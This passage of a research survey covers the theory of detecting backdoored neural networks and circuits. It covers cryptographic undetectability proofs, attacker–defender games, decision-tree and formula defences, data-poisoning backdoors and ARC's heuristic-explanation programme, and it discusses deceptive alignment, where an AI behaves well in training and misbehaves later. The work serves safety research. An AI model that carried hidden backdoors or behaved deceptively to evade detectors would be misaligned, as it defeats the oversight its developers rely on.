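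The trace need not be a mechanism in any interesting sense, and might be no more meaningful than the programmer's name in a comment. Without an agreed definition of a mechanism, this objection has no clear answer, and the negative result about comparison is weaker than it first appears. The objection is weaker when the two programs behave differently on some input, as with a backdoor, because the obfuscator has to preserve that difference.

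### Backdoors that an inspector cannot detect

Indistinguishability obfuscation does not directly cover a backdoored network, because the network's outputs differ from the clean version's on its triggers. A stronger notion, differing-inputs obfuscation, would make any two programs look alike as long as nobody can feasibly find an input on which they differ. *On the Implausibility of Differing-Inputs Obfuscation and Extractable Witness Encryption*, by Garg, Gentry and colleagues, gives reasons to doubt that this is possible for all programs when the inspector may also have side information about them. Researchers have therefore proved results about backdoors separately.

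Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved in 2022 that if one-way functions exist, someone can plant a backdoor in a model so that no efficient inspector with black-box access can find an input on which the backdoored and original models give different outputs. Under stronger assumptions, they proved that for some networks with one hidden layer, an efficient inspector cannot distinguish the backdoored model from an honest one even with white-box access. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues proved, without relying on unproved assumptions, that for a class of deep networks with a fixed random first layer, an inspector with white-box access and unlimited computing time cannot reliably distinguish backdoored networks from honest ones.

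We can conclude less about mechanisms from the July result than its strength suggests. Honestly trained networks of this class also have pairs of very different inputs that produce almost the same output. The person who plants the backdoor knows how to find such pairs, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody else can find them efficiently. An inspector with unlimited time could find them, but would find them in honestly trained networks too. Backdoored and honestly trained networks differ mostly in what the trainer knows, so there may be no second mechanism for a discriminator to detect.

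All three results concern static detection. At run time, a defender can counter the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues by running the network on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and averaging the outputs, if the network's output changes smoothly enough.

### Failure with the trigger in hand

*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) studies run-time detection as a game between an attacker and a defender. The defender gets, with equal probability, either a clean function and an ordinary random input or a backdoored function and its trigger, and has to say which. To decide, the defender can read the function's complete description, run it, and draw further random inputs.

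Their Theorem 5.5 concerns functions that polynomial-size Boolean circuits can compute. If one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscators exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing against every attacker. More precisely, for n input bits and any polynomial p(n), no polynomial-time defender can guarantee a success rate of ½ + 1/p(n) as n grows.

In the proof, the backdoored circuit differs from the clean one on a single input out of 2ⁿ. The defender is given this input and must decide whether the circuit's output on it is correct. The clean circuit's outputs look random to anyone without the attacker's secret key, so the defender cannot infer the correct output from the outputs on other inputs. The circuit is also obfuscated, so no efficient procedure can recognise signs inside it that it treats this input differently.

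The proof gets from the clean case to the backdoored case in three steps and shows that the defender cannot notice any of them:

1. Replace the ordinary input with the trigger. The rules of the game require a randomly drawn trigger, so before anyone changes the circuit, the trigger is just another random input.
2. Replace the clean circuit with a differently built one that behaves identically on every input. Obfuscation makes the two look alike.
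3. Change the output on the trigger. The correct output looked like a coin flip to the defender, so the opposite output looks equally plausible.

To do noticeably better than guessing, a defender would have to detect at least one of these steps, which would mean breaking either the obfuscator or the one-way function that makes the outputs look random. A defender with unlimited computing time could win this game using the same information.

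The theorem also applies to neural networks, because ReLU units can implement logic gates. For bits x and y, max(0, x + y − 1) computes "x and y", and 1 − x computes "not x". Replacing each gate with such units converts any Boolean circuit into a network of similar size, so a detector that worked on every network would also work on every circuit.

Theorem 5.5 settles the construction question but not the attribution question. Every backdoored circuit has an efficient detector, a program that stores the trigger and compares each input with it. The theorem implies that no efficient method can produce such a program from the circuit alone. As Christiano and colleagues pointed out, a defender with the attacker's secret key could easily detect the trigger. The theorem therefore doesn't provide the counterexample Christiano asked for in 2022, a case where no efficient way to identify the mechanism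 is known even for one particular function. It does rule out a universal detector that needs no extra information, but he already thought such a detector was implausible.

### The assumptions in late 2026

The coNP-completeness results don't rely on any unproved assumption, and they imply that no efficient procedure exists if P ≠ NP. Theorem 5.5 relies on the stronger assumption that one-way functions and efficient obfuscators exist.

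Three other well-known hardness hypotheses were refuted in October 2026. Two of them concerned 3SUM, which asks for three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero, and all-pairs shortest paths, which asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. Most researchers believed that these problems took about n² and n³ steps, respectively. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presented algorithms that reduce the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Both problems already had polynomial-time algorithms, so the results do not affect any claim that a problem has no polynomial-time algorithm.

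The exponential time hypothesis is more relevant here. It stated that satisfiability with n variables and three conditions per clause takes time that grows like 2 to the power of some fixed multiple of n. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reported that OpenAI found an algorithm whose exponent grows like n × log log n ÷ √(log n). This exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n, so the algorithm is still far from polynomial time. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring a constant factor, the exponent is still n when n is 65,536, and is three quarters of n when n is 2⁶⁴.

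Stargalla and colleagues had used the exponential time hypothesis to prove a lower limit on the time needed to decide whether a ReLU network's function has any creases, so that result has lost its support. Their proof that comparing networks is coNP-complete does not use the hypothesis, so it remains valid.

The blog post in Computational Complexity also explains why the October results need not weaken belief in P ≠ NP. An efficient algorithm for satisfiability would solve every problem in NP, which many researchers find hard to believe. No comparable theorem supported the three refuted hypotheses. People accepted them largely because many researchers had looked for faster algorithms and found none.

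Cryptographic assumptions are more like the hypotheses that were disproved. Nobody has shown that solving the problems behind obfuscation efficiently would make P equal to NP, and confidence in the assumptions comes mainly from years of failed attacks. Those failures are weaker evidence now that AI systems are finding algorithms that people had missed. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that neural networks had not compromised any standardised cryptographic method and that nobody expected them to. By December, no such compromise was publicly known, but it was harder to claim that nobody expected one.

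Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the National Security Agency (NSA) called for an immediate move to newer encryption after the AI companies' disclosures to the US government. On 3 December, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. According to Matishak and Martin, the NSA's guidance left its lattice-based standards unchanged. Basu and Sabin reported that Aaronson was nonetheless "virtually certain" that AI companies were holding back cryptographic discoveries.

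The failure of one candidate one-way function need not undermine Theorem 5.5, but obfuscation is more vulnerable because it needs several specific assumptions to hold at once. The first construction by Jain, Lin and Sahai used four assumptions, including one about lattices, but their later version dropped the lattice assumption. Anthropic's findings concerned structured lattices, whereas the first construction relied on a problem about general lattices.

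The proofs for these obfuscators also assume that the underlying problems resist attackers who have somewhat more than polynomial time. They need this stronger assumption because a security proof seems to have to check whether two circuits agree on every input, which may mean trying all 2ⁿ of them. OpenAI's satisfiability algorithm does not contradict the assumption, since it takes far longer than the attacks the assumption rules out. No published result had overturned the basis of Theorem 5.5 by early December 2026, but the case for believing it was weaker than a year earlier.

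### Worst cases and trained networks

Even if all the assumptions hold, the proofs concern the worst case. An NP-complete problem can be easy on most of the examples people care about, and programs called SAT solvers routinely solve large formulas from industry. A proof can rule out a universal detector by showing that every detector fails on some network, and that network might be one that no training process would ever produce.

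In the proof of Theorem 5.5, both the clean circuit and the backdoored one are obfuscated. A cautious company could refuse to use any deliberately obfuscated network, and the theorem would not cover the rest. Bogdanov and colleagues made a similar criticism of a 2024 proof that used obfuscation to plant backdoors in neural networks and language models. The honest models in that proof also had to contain obfuscated circuits, which made them contrived.

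Jacob Hilton, one of the four researchers behind Theorem 5.5, addressed this objection in ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. Deceptive alignment is the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training to get the chance to behave badly later. The analogy treats ordinary training as the attacker and the situation in which the system misbehaves as the trigger. Hilton granted that training is very unlikely to produce the exact kind of circuit in the proof. He thought it much more plausible that training obfuscates a network in an informal sense, since researchers still largely don't understand most trained networks.

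Hilton's reply gives a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it uses "obfuscated" in a much weaker sense. An obfuscator in the formal sense defeats every efficient procedure, including ones that nobody has invented. The opacity of trained networks shows only that researchers have not yet found a procedure that works. The Fermat test was opaque in this weaker sense for decades, until Miller and Rabin found an efficient way to tell apart the two reasons a number can pass it. Ordinary training also rewards correct outputs and doesn't particularly favour mechanisms that are hard to detect. If developers trained a network to pass a detector, however, training might favour mechanisms that the detector misses.

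If a network is opaque only in the informal sense, better methods might succeed, but if it is obfuscated in the formal sense, no efficient method that examines only the finished network can work. This difference matters for research, but it may have no practical effect for a company that must decide now whether to trust a network, since the company has no detector either way.

How much the worst case matters also depends on what researchers want. ARC acknowledged that an artificial pair of indistinguishable mechanisms might interest only theorists, but it wanted methods guaranteed to work in every case, so even an exotic counterexample was useful. A developer who would accept a detector that works on most trained networks can give the proofs much less weight.

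Training also differs from the attacker in Theorem 5.5 because the attacker keeps the key secret, whereas a developer can record the whole training process. Hilton suggested that this record might make detection feasible even for an obfuscated network, much as the secret key would in the theorem.

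## Proofs that an efficient procedure exists for simpler functions

Theorem 5.5 rules out an efficient detector that works on every function a polynomial-size Boolean circuit can compute. Christiano and colleagues proved that efficient detectors do exist for several narrower classes of functions. They used the same game for the positive and negative results, and the outcome depends heavily on the order of moves.

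### The rules of the game

The game concerns a class of functions that take n bits and output 0 or 1, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. Networks with longer outputs fit if one considers a single output bit at a time. The game has five steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an original function f from the class and a probability distribution over inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger.
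3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses an altered function f* from the same class. The two functions must give different outputs on the trigger, but may differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from the distribution.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f* with the trigger.
5. The defender accepts or rejects.

The defender wins by accepting f or rejecting f*, or if the attacker's f* breaks the conditions in step 3. The defender's confidence is the probability of winning that their method guarantees against every attacker. Guessing gives a confidence of one half.

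An attacker who could choose the trigger could take any two functions that agree almost everywhere and pick an input on which they differ. A random trigger prevents this, but only if the attacker has to choose f before seeing the trigger. Christiano and colleagues used indicator functions, each of which outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others, to show why this order matters.

If the attacker saw the trigger first, they could let f be the indicator of the trigger and f* the indicator of some other random input. These functions differ on only two of the 2ⁿ inputs, and the attacker has in effect removed a backdoor from f instead of adding one. A defender who receives f with a fresh input sees the indicator of one random input and a second, unrelated input, and so does a defender who receives f* with the trigger. Even unlimited computing time would not help the defender tell the two cases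 apart, because the pairs have the same probability distribution in both.

Under the actual rules, the attacker must choose f before the trigger is drawn. If inputs are uniformly random, f will almost certainly output 0 on the trigger. The altered function must then be the one indicator function that outputs 1 on the trigger, so the defender can reject whenever the output is 1. With 20-bit inputs, a defender who receives f wrongly rejects it about one time in a million.

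### How well an unlimited defender can do

Indicator functions are easy to defend because the class is so limited. In machine learning theory, the usual measure of how limited a class is is its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class shatters. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to those inputs, some function in the class gives exactly those outputs. Indicator functions shatter any single input, but none of them outputs 1 on two inputs, so their VC dimension is 1. The class of all functions on n bits shatters all 2ⁿ inputs, so its VC dimension is 2ⁿ. According to ARC, the VC dimension of neural networks is similar to their number of parameters.

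Theorem 4.1 gives the best confidence a defender with unlimited computing time can achieve. For a class with VC dimension d, it is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) stands for a quantity between two fixed multiples of dε. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, dε is 0.001, so the failure rate is of the order of 0.1%. The proof gives explicit multiples, which put the best possible failure rate between about 0.05% and 1.5%. If ε is 1/(d − 1) or more, the defender can do no better than guess.

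The failure rate cannot be lower than 0.05%. Suppose the class shatters 1,000 inputs, meaning that it contains a function for every pattern of outputs on them. The attacker gives 999 of them a probability of one in a million each and puts the remaining probability on the last one. The original function has random outputs on the 999 inputs, and the altered function flips the output on the trigger. Every pattern of outputs on the 999 inputs is equally likely, so the defender has to guess whenever the input is one of them. That happens in about 0.1% of games, and half of the guesses are wrong.

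The defence that achieves 1.5% uses retraining and voting. The defender draws 200,000 random inputs, labels them by running the function they received, and uses these labels to predict the output on the suspicious input. They repeat this with many fresh batches and take a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the function's actual output, the defender rejects the input.

This works even when the defender has the altered function, some of whose labels may be wrong. The two functions differ on at most one input in a million, so a batch of 200,000 has at most a 20% chance of including an input where they differ. Most batches therefore contain only labels the original function would also have given, and the predictions from them approximate the original's output on the trigger. Larger batches would make each prediction more accurate but more likely to include an altered label, so the defender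 votes over many moderate-sized batches instead of training once on a huge one.

The defence also depends on the trigger being random. Learning from random examples gives accurate predictions for most inputs from the same distribution but can fail on particular ones, and an attacker who could choose the trigger would choose an input where it fails.

In the full version of their paper, Christiano and colleagues give a variation of this defence that requires no training. The defender picks a random function from the neighbourhood of the one they received. The probability of picking a function falls exponentially with how often it disagrees with the received one, at a rate m that the defender sets. The defender rejects if the two functions disagree on the suspicious input. Because f and f* differ so rarely, no function is more than e^(2mε) times as likely to be picked when the defender receives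 f* as when they receive f. With m at 100,000 and ε at one in a million, that factor is about 1.22. So a function picked from near f* predicts the original's output on the trigger almost as reliably as one picked from near f. For a suitable choice of m, the failure rate is only a logarithmic factor worse than in Theorem 4.1.

### From learning to efficient defence

The prediction method in the proof of Theorem 4.1 takes exponential time, but an efficient learning algorithm can replace it where one exists. A class of functions is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can take random labelled examples of any function in the class and, with high probability, output a program that is right on nearly all further inputs from the same distribution. Christiano and colleagues prove in Corollary 5.2 that every such class is also efficiently defendable.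 This means that a polynomial-time defender can reach any desired confidence below 1 as long as ε is less than one divided by some polynomial in the input length and the inverse of the failure rate.

Parity functions, which output the parity of an unknown subset of their n input bits, are one example. Each labelled example gives a linear equation about which bits are in the subset, and solving a modest number of these equations yields a function that is correct on almost all inputs. A defender can therefore detect triggers in this class by relearning the function from several batches of examples and comparing outputs.

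Some classes are easy to defend but impossible to learn efficiently, so the converse is false. One example is a class of 2ⁿ functions, each with completely random outputs. Any two of these functions differ on about half of all inputs, so when inputs are uniformly random, the attacker cannot find an f* close enough to f, and the defender can safely accept everything. But no efficient algorithm can learn such a function, since its outputs on some inputs give no information about its outputs on others.

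That defence works only because the attacker cannot change a function's output on the trigger alone. Christiano and colleagues then let the attacker do this by allowing each function one exception, an input listed in its description with its own output. The defender can still read the description and check whether the suspicious input is the exception. This defence uses white-box access and needs no learning.

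These examples assume that every program can read from an enormous shared table of random bits. Christiano and colleagues conjectured that a similar class exists without the table if one-way functions exist. Decision trees are a more natural class in which inspection is faster than learning.

### A defence that checks only depth

A decision tree checks one input bit at a time. The value of each bit determines which bit the tree checks next, until the path ends at a leaf that holds the output. The depth of a leaf is the number of different bits on the path to it. If inputs are uniformly random, an input reaches a particular leaf of depth k with probability 1/2ᵏ, because each of the k bits must have the right value.

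The defender follows the suspicious input to its leaf and rejects if the leaf is too deep. They don't run the tree on any other input.

For example, suppose the original tree outputs the first of four bits, so both its leaves have depth 1, and the attacker wants to change the output on 0110 only. One altered tree checks bits 2, 3 and 4, outputs 1 if they are 1, 1 and 0, and otherwise outputs the first bit. This changes the output only on 0110, but 0110 now ends at a leaf of depth 3.

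Choosing a different tree doesn't avoid this. Any input that matches the trigger on every bit that either tree checks along the trigger's path reaches the same two leaves as the trigger, so the trees disagree on that input too. If the leaves have depths j and k, such inputs make up at least 1/2^(j+k) of all inputs, and the trees may disagree on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. In the example, ε is 1/16, so the depths must add up to at least 4, and they are 1 and 3.

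Suppose that trees have at most 1,024 leaves and that ε is 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. The two depths must add up to at least 40, so at least one tree has depth 20 or more at the trigger. Each leaf at depth 20 or more receives at most 1/2²⁰ of random inputs, so all such leaves in one tree together receive at most 1,024/2²⁰, or about 0.1%. The attacker chose the original tree without knowing the trigger, which is a random input, so the trigger reaches such a leaf in the original tree at most about 0.1% of the time. Otherwise, the altered tree must have depth 20 or more at the trigger. A defender who rejects any tree that deep at the trigger therefore fails in at most about 0.1% of games.

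The proof requires uniformly random inputs. If two bits always matched, for instance, checking the second one would add depth without making an input less likely to reach the leaf.

Retraining also works on decision trees. Christiano and colleagues knew of no efficient algorithm that learns them from uniformly random examples alone, but efficient algorithms exist that can also query the tree on chosen inputs, and a defender who has the tree can supply those outputs. These algorithms generally need to evaluate the tree many times, while the depth check takes about as long as one evaluation. More importantly, the depth check uses the way the tree arrived at its output. Christiano and colleagues called such defences mechanistic. For decision trees with uniform inputs, the depth check settles both the attribution and construction questions, since the same simple procedure works on every tree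 and needs no key.

### A formula with no rare signals

Thomas Read found a family of Boolean formulas that defeats one extension of this idea. Boolean formulas combine bits using "and", "or" and "not" gates. Instead of measuring depth, the defender looks at the values entering each gate and rejects if some gate receives a combination that is rare on random inputs.

Write xy for "x and y", and ∨ for "or". In the four-bit case, the original formula is x₃x₄ and the altered one is

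((x₁ ∨ x₄x₂)x₂ ∨ x₄x₃)x₃.

Multiplying this out gives x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₂x₃x₄ ∨ x₃x₄. The middle term is redundant because it is 1 only when x₃x₄ is also 1, which leaves x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₃x₄. So the altered formula differs from the original only when the first three bits are 1 and the last is 0, which is the input 1110. On that input, the six gates receive these values:

| Gate | Values received on 1110 | Inputs out of 16 that give the same values |
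|---|---|---|
| x₄ and x₂ | 0, 1 | 4 |
| x₁ or the result of gate 1 | 1, 0 | 6 |
| Result of gate 2 and x₂ | 1, 1 | 6 |
| x₄ and x₃ | 0, 1 | 4 |
| Result of gate 3 or result of gate 4 | 1, 0 | 4 |
| Result of gate 5 and x₃ | 1, 1 | 5 |

Every gate receives a pair of values that at least a quarter of all inputs produce, so nothing about 1110 stands out.

With four bits, nothing is very rare, but the same pattern holds for longer inputs. With n bits, the altered formula differs from the original on only one of the 2ⁿ inputs, yet each gate receives each possible pair of values on at least one eighth of random inputs. The multiplied-out version has the same outputs but makes the backdoor obvious. It contains the term x₁x₂…xₙ₋₁, which is 1 on the trigger but on only one in 2ⁿ⁻¹ random inputs, or about one in a trillion when n is 41.

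Considering all the gates together doesn't help either. The values entering them include every input bit, so each input produces a different combination, and the trigger's combination is no rarer than any other.

Christiano and colleagues suggested that a defender might rewrite the formula before looking for rare signals, but they did not offer a general method for doing so. Multiplying out works for Read's example but can make other formulas exponentially longer. The example also affects what counts as a mechanism, because the same function can be written with or without a rarely active part.

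They left open whether an efficient defence exists for all polynomial-size formulas. These can compute the same functions as Boolean circuits of logarithmic depth, in which the longest chain of gates grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. For example, XORing bits in pairs, then XORing the results in pairs, and so on, computes the parity of 1,024 bits in ten layers. If a certain problem about cube roots, related to RSA encryption, is as hard as cryptographers believe, then no efficient algorithm can learn such circuits, so retraining would not work as an efficient defence for this class. The proof of Theorem 5.5 doesn't settle the question either, because obfuscating a shallow circuit may produce a deep one.

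The question still seems to be open. The answer would matter for neural networks because a network with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can be converted efficiently into a logarithmic-depth circuit for each output bit. A defence for these circuits would therefore cover a single pass through many practical networks, but only under the rules of the game.

### When the attacker chooses the input

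Real attackers can usually choose their triggers, so some defences make assumptions about the task instead. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), in which Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues introduced undetectable backdoors, also describes a defence of this type, which averages the network's outputs over noisy copies of the input. It targets backdoors that turn any input into a trigger by changing it slightly.

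Adding noise to two nearby inputs gives almost the same distribution of noisy copies, so the average outputs over those copies must be close. If outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ in each coordinate, moving the input by a distance r changes the average by at most about 3.84r/σ. With σ = 40 and r = 1, the change is less than 0.1, so a perturbation this small can no longer flip a clear decision.

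This guarantee holds for any network, however maliciously designed. The theorem assumes smoothness in the correct outputs and the distribution of inputs, whereas ARC described the defence as needing a smoothness assumption about the model. Averaging smooths out the network's outputs, which preserves accuracy only if the correct output changes slowly as the input changes. If the correct output changes by at most L per unit of distance and the input has k coordinates, averaging adds at most 2Lσ√k to the average error. With 10,000 coordinates and σ = 40, this is 8,000L, so the guarantee is useful only when L is tiny. A defender can measure the averaged network's accuracy directly, and it may be better than the theorem guarantees.

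An attacker who can change inputs by much more than σ without anyone noticing can still get past this defence. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, pointed out that an attacker who cares about one input can also corrupt the network's outputs on the whole region around it, with no noticeable effect on overall accuracy. The average will then be stable but wrong. It is also unclear how well averaging works in practice against the undetectable backdoors. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes a working version of one of them, but leaves testing this defence to future work.

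Goldwasser and colleagues proposed using distant inputs instead of nearby ones. Suppose the correct output is 3x + 2, but an attacker has changed the network's output at x = 5 from 17 to 100. The network still outputs 5 at x = 1 and 11 at x = 3, and the line through these points gives 17 at x = 5. With many input variables, the defender picks two random points on a line through the suspicious input, uses their outputs to estimate the correct output there, then repeats the process and takes the median estimate. Each point, taken separately, is uniformly random, and the attacker can corrupt only a small share of all inputs, so most of these points have reliable outputs even though the attacker knows the suspicious input in advance.

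The number of runs this takes does not depend on the number of input variables, and the defender needs no new labelled data. But small errors in the network's outputs can grow in proportion to the number of variables. The correct outputs must also be close to a linear function or, in a more general version, to a polynomial. Few of the tasks people give to large networks are that simple.

Goldwasser and colleagues' method also removes a backdoor's effect without determining whether there was a backdoor. That is enough for someone who only needs a safe output. One could try to attribute the network's output to a mechanism by comparing it with the repaired output, but a mismatch might also come from an ordinary error. The proof therefore shows that harm can be avoided, but it bears only indirectly on whether mechanisms can be told apart.

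Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, proved a more general result that covers every classification task that can be learned efficiently enough. They compared attackers and defenders whose computing budgets differ roughly quadratically, such as a trillion operations against a million. They showed that each task has either a defence or an attack that succeeds against every opponent with the smaller budget. Such a defence either answers mostly correctly or detects the attack. Such an attack makes defenders answer mostly wrongly, and they can't distinguish it from ordinary inputs. The theorem doesn't determine which of these exists for a given task.

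Gluch and colleagues also studied tasks with many acceptable outputs, such as writing text. Under several cryptographic assumptions, they constructed a task for which a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input can withstand attacks that defeat every fixed model with the same training budget. Their results concern wrong answers in general, not hidden mechanisms, but they support ARC's view that a defender benefits from being able to wait for the suspicious input.

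### Backdoors that come from training data

In Christiano and colleagues' game, the attacker can write the altered function directly. Many real backdoors instead come from poisoned training data, in which an attacker has mislabeled examples that contain a trigger. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that such an attacker cannot have the kind of advantage that a secret key gives in Theorem 5.5.

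Suppose an attacker trains a network using a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers, and the rule affects training only through the labels. If the trained network misbehaves on the triggers and nowhere else, it has learned the rule from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples of triggers and ordinary inputs as the attacker used can run the same training process and get a network that recognises triggers about as well. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

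Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules with the same form but different kinds of secret key. When the key was a single secret position, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to recover the rule rose together. When the key made the rule as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

This doesn't contradict Theorem 5.5, because the attacker there builds an obfuscated circuit without having to train it. It also doesn't apply to the 2022 undetectable backdoors that tamper with the random numbers used in training. The main practical limitation is that the defender needs many labelled triggers. A company that has never seen its network misbehave has none, and obtaining them may be the hardest part of the problem.

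### How much applies to trained networks

ARC was mainly interested in deceptive alignment, where ordinary training takes the place of the attacker. If a deceptive system differed from a well-behaved one on much more than a fraction 1/d of inputs, the difference would show up often during training, and training would remove it. This assumes that the number of training examples is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. The differences that survive therefore seem likely to be rare enough for the defence in Theorem 4.1 to work, at least with unlimited computing time.

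ARC nevertheless doubted that the defence would transfer. The real difference between the two systems is that one of them reasons about whether it is in training. Nobody knew how to formalise that difference, so the random trigger was a convenient substitute. But the situations in which a deceptive system misbehaves depend on its reasoning and are not a random sample. Retraining might also fail, because if ordinary training produced a deceptive system, training a new one on its outputs might produce another for the same reasons. ARC also worried that methods that favour "normal" functions over strange ones might favour deception, because strategies that reason about how to reach a goal may be deeper and more general than the alternatives.

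The vault raises a similar difficulty. In the game, the attacker has to build the altered function around a random trigger, whereas in the vault the predictor comes first and the system then searches for a plan whose predicted footage looks good. As with 561, this search can find rare inputs that random draws would almost never produce.

ARC suggested changing the game to bring it closer to these cases. For example, the attacker might be allowed to choose any trigger that meets a condition that takes a lot of computation to check, or might have limited computing power. The original function might also have to come from training on a dataset. These changes would replace the random trigger with restrictions that a real training process could plausibly satisfy.

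Christiano and colleagues expected mechanistic defences to transfer better than retraining. If a system misbehaves because some internal process infers that training is over, that process should be active on the trigger and inactive on most ordinary inputs, whether or not the trigger was chosen at random. A defence could then detect the process without training a replacement for the system. However, they had few examples of such defences. The depth check works because a deep leaf in a decision tree is always rarely reached, but Read's formulas show that gates in a circuit need not reveal a rare event in any comparable way.

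## The conjecture that every surprising behaviour has a checkable explanation

Retraining, averaging and the depth check each protect a limited class of functions. ARC wanted a method for any trained network, based on an explanation of the network's normal behaviour. Its plan had three steps:

1. Define what counts as an explanation.
2. Find an explanation for the network's behaviour on trusted examples.
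3. Check whether that explanation covers a new output.

The third step is telling mechanisms apart, such as a safe diamond and a planted picture of one. ARC expected this step and the first to be possible. It saw the second as the main technical risk, because the explanation has to be specific enough to leave out tampering.

ARC illustrated this with a deliberately simplified example. Suppose a predictor often shows human faces, and researchers find a neuron that is active when a person stands in front of the camera and that makes a face appear in the predicted footage. This neuron explains the faces and also distinguishes real ones from planted pictures, since it should be inactive when nobody is there. ARC did not expect real networks to contain such a neuron, but argued that a more complicated representation would make explaining the faces and identifying the real ones harder in the same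 way.

ARC therefore compared the conjecture that an efficient procedure can find explanations this specific with the conjecture that one can find a discriminator. If the second is false, even perfect labels for every situation would not let anyone train a reporter to recognise tampering. ARC had no strong argument for either conjecture in the worst case, and no compelling counterexample.

### Explanations that are not proofs

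The explanations ARC has in mind are heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity using reasonable but unproved assumptions, usually that two things are independent. A comment on *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the approach as treating parts of a system as noise, or as independent of each other, given what one has observed so far.

In the formula "(x₁ or x₂) and (x₁ or x₃)", each bracket is true on three quarters of random inputs. If the brackets were independent, the formula would be true on 9/16 of inputs, but the correct share is 10/16 because both brackets contain x₁. An argument that accounts for the shared x₁ gets the right answer. An explanation of a large network would be a vast collection of such corrections. It could be as long as the network and make no sense to a person, provided that an algorithm could use it.

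ARC's belief that such explanations exist comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, instead of the predicted 10%, mathematicians would expect to find out why.

The explanation need not be a proof. Primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave remainder 1. The rough explanation is that primes and their powers together divide evenly between the two groups, and the squares of odd primes all leave remainder 1. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), by Eric Neyman, noted that the only proof of this bias assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, but the standard argument also assumes a separate conjecture, that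 the zeros in question have no unexpected linear relations among them.

### The conjecture

Neyman proposed a precise version of the principle for reversible Boolean circuits. Every gate in these circuits sends different inputs to different outputs, so the circuit shuffles the possible bit strings. The conjecture concerns a reversible circuit C with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. C has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

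The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives C and an advice string π, such that:

- for every C with property P, there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible Boolean circuits, no such π exists.

Neyman suggested building a random circuit of this type from n² layers of n gates. Each gate takes three bits and applies one of the 40,320 possible shuffles of the eight three-bit strings, and the wiring between layers is random.

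To see why P would be an outrageous coincidence, suppose that C were a completely random shuffle. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of about 2^(−n) of producing an output that does too. The chance that none of them does is about

(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

When n is 20, about a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros, and each has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of violating P, so we would expect about a million violations. The chance of no violations is about 10^(−455,000). Fewer than 10^(70,000) Boolean circuits fit Neyman's description for this n, so we would not expect even one of them to satisfy P by chance.

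Some circuits have P anyway. For example, if C flips every bit, an input ending in zeros always produces an output ending in ones. This circuit has P because of an obvious structure that a random shuffle lacks. The conjecture is, in effect, that every Boolean circuit with P has some structure of this kind, which short advice can identify and an efficient procedure can check.

ARC tried several simpler statements first. One concerned Boolean circuits that output 1 on every input, but many natural kinds of random circuit do this anyway, and a verifier could check most cases by trying a few random inputs. Another concerned graphs with far too many triangles. A random graph with three groups of 10,000 points, and a one-in-a-hundred chance of each link between groups, has about a million triangles, so well over ten million would be an outrageous coincidence. An ARC researcher stated in the comments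 on *A computational no-coincidence principle* that the principle is provably true for triangles. It holds even for a verifier that runs in time proportional to the number of links, which is too little time to count the triangles. ARC concluded that graphs were too simple to be an interesting test.

### A weaker claim than NP = coNP

Deciding whether a reversible Boolean circuit has P is coNP-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem in coNP. The proof takes any Boolean circuit A with n input bits and one output bit, and uses it to build a circuit C′ whose 3n input bits form three blocks x, y and z of n bits each. C′ outputs (x, y, z) unchanged if A(x) = 1, and flips every bit of z if A(x) = 0. Applying C′ twice restores the original input, so C′ is reversible.

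An input ends in n zeros when z is all zeros. If A(x) = 1 for some x, then C′ leaves the zeros unchanged for that x and P fails. If A(x) = 0 for every x, then C′ always turns the zeros into ones and P holds. So P(C′) holds exactly when A is unsatisfiable. A footnote in Neyman's post mistakenly has "satisfiable" here, but the conclusion is right because unsatisfiability is coNP-complete.

If V rejected all advice for every Boolean circuit without P, any advice it accepted would be a short, checkable proof that the circuit has P. Because P is coNP-hard, every yes answer to a problem in coNP would also have such a proof, so NP would equal coNP. Most complexity theorists, and ARC, believe that NP and coNP are different.

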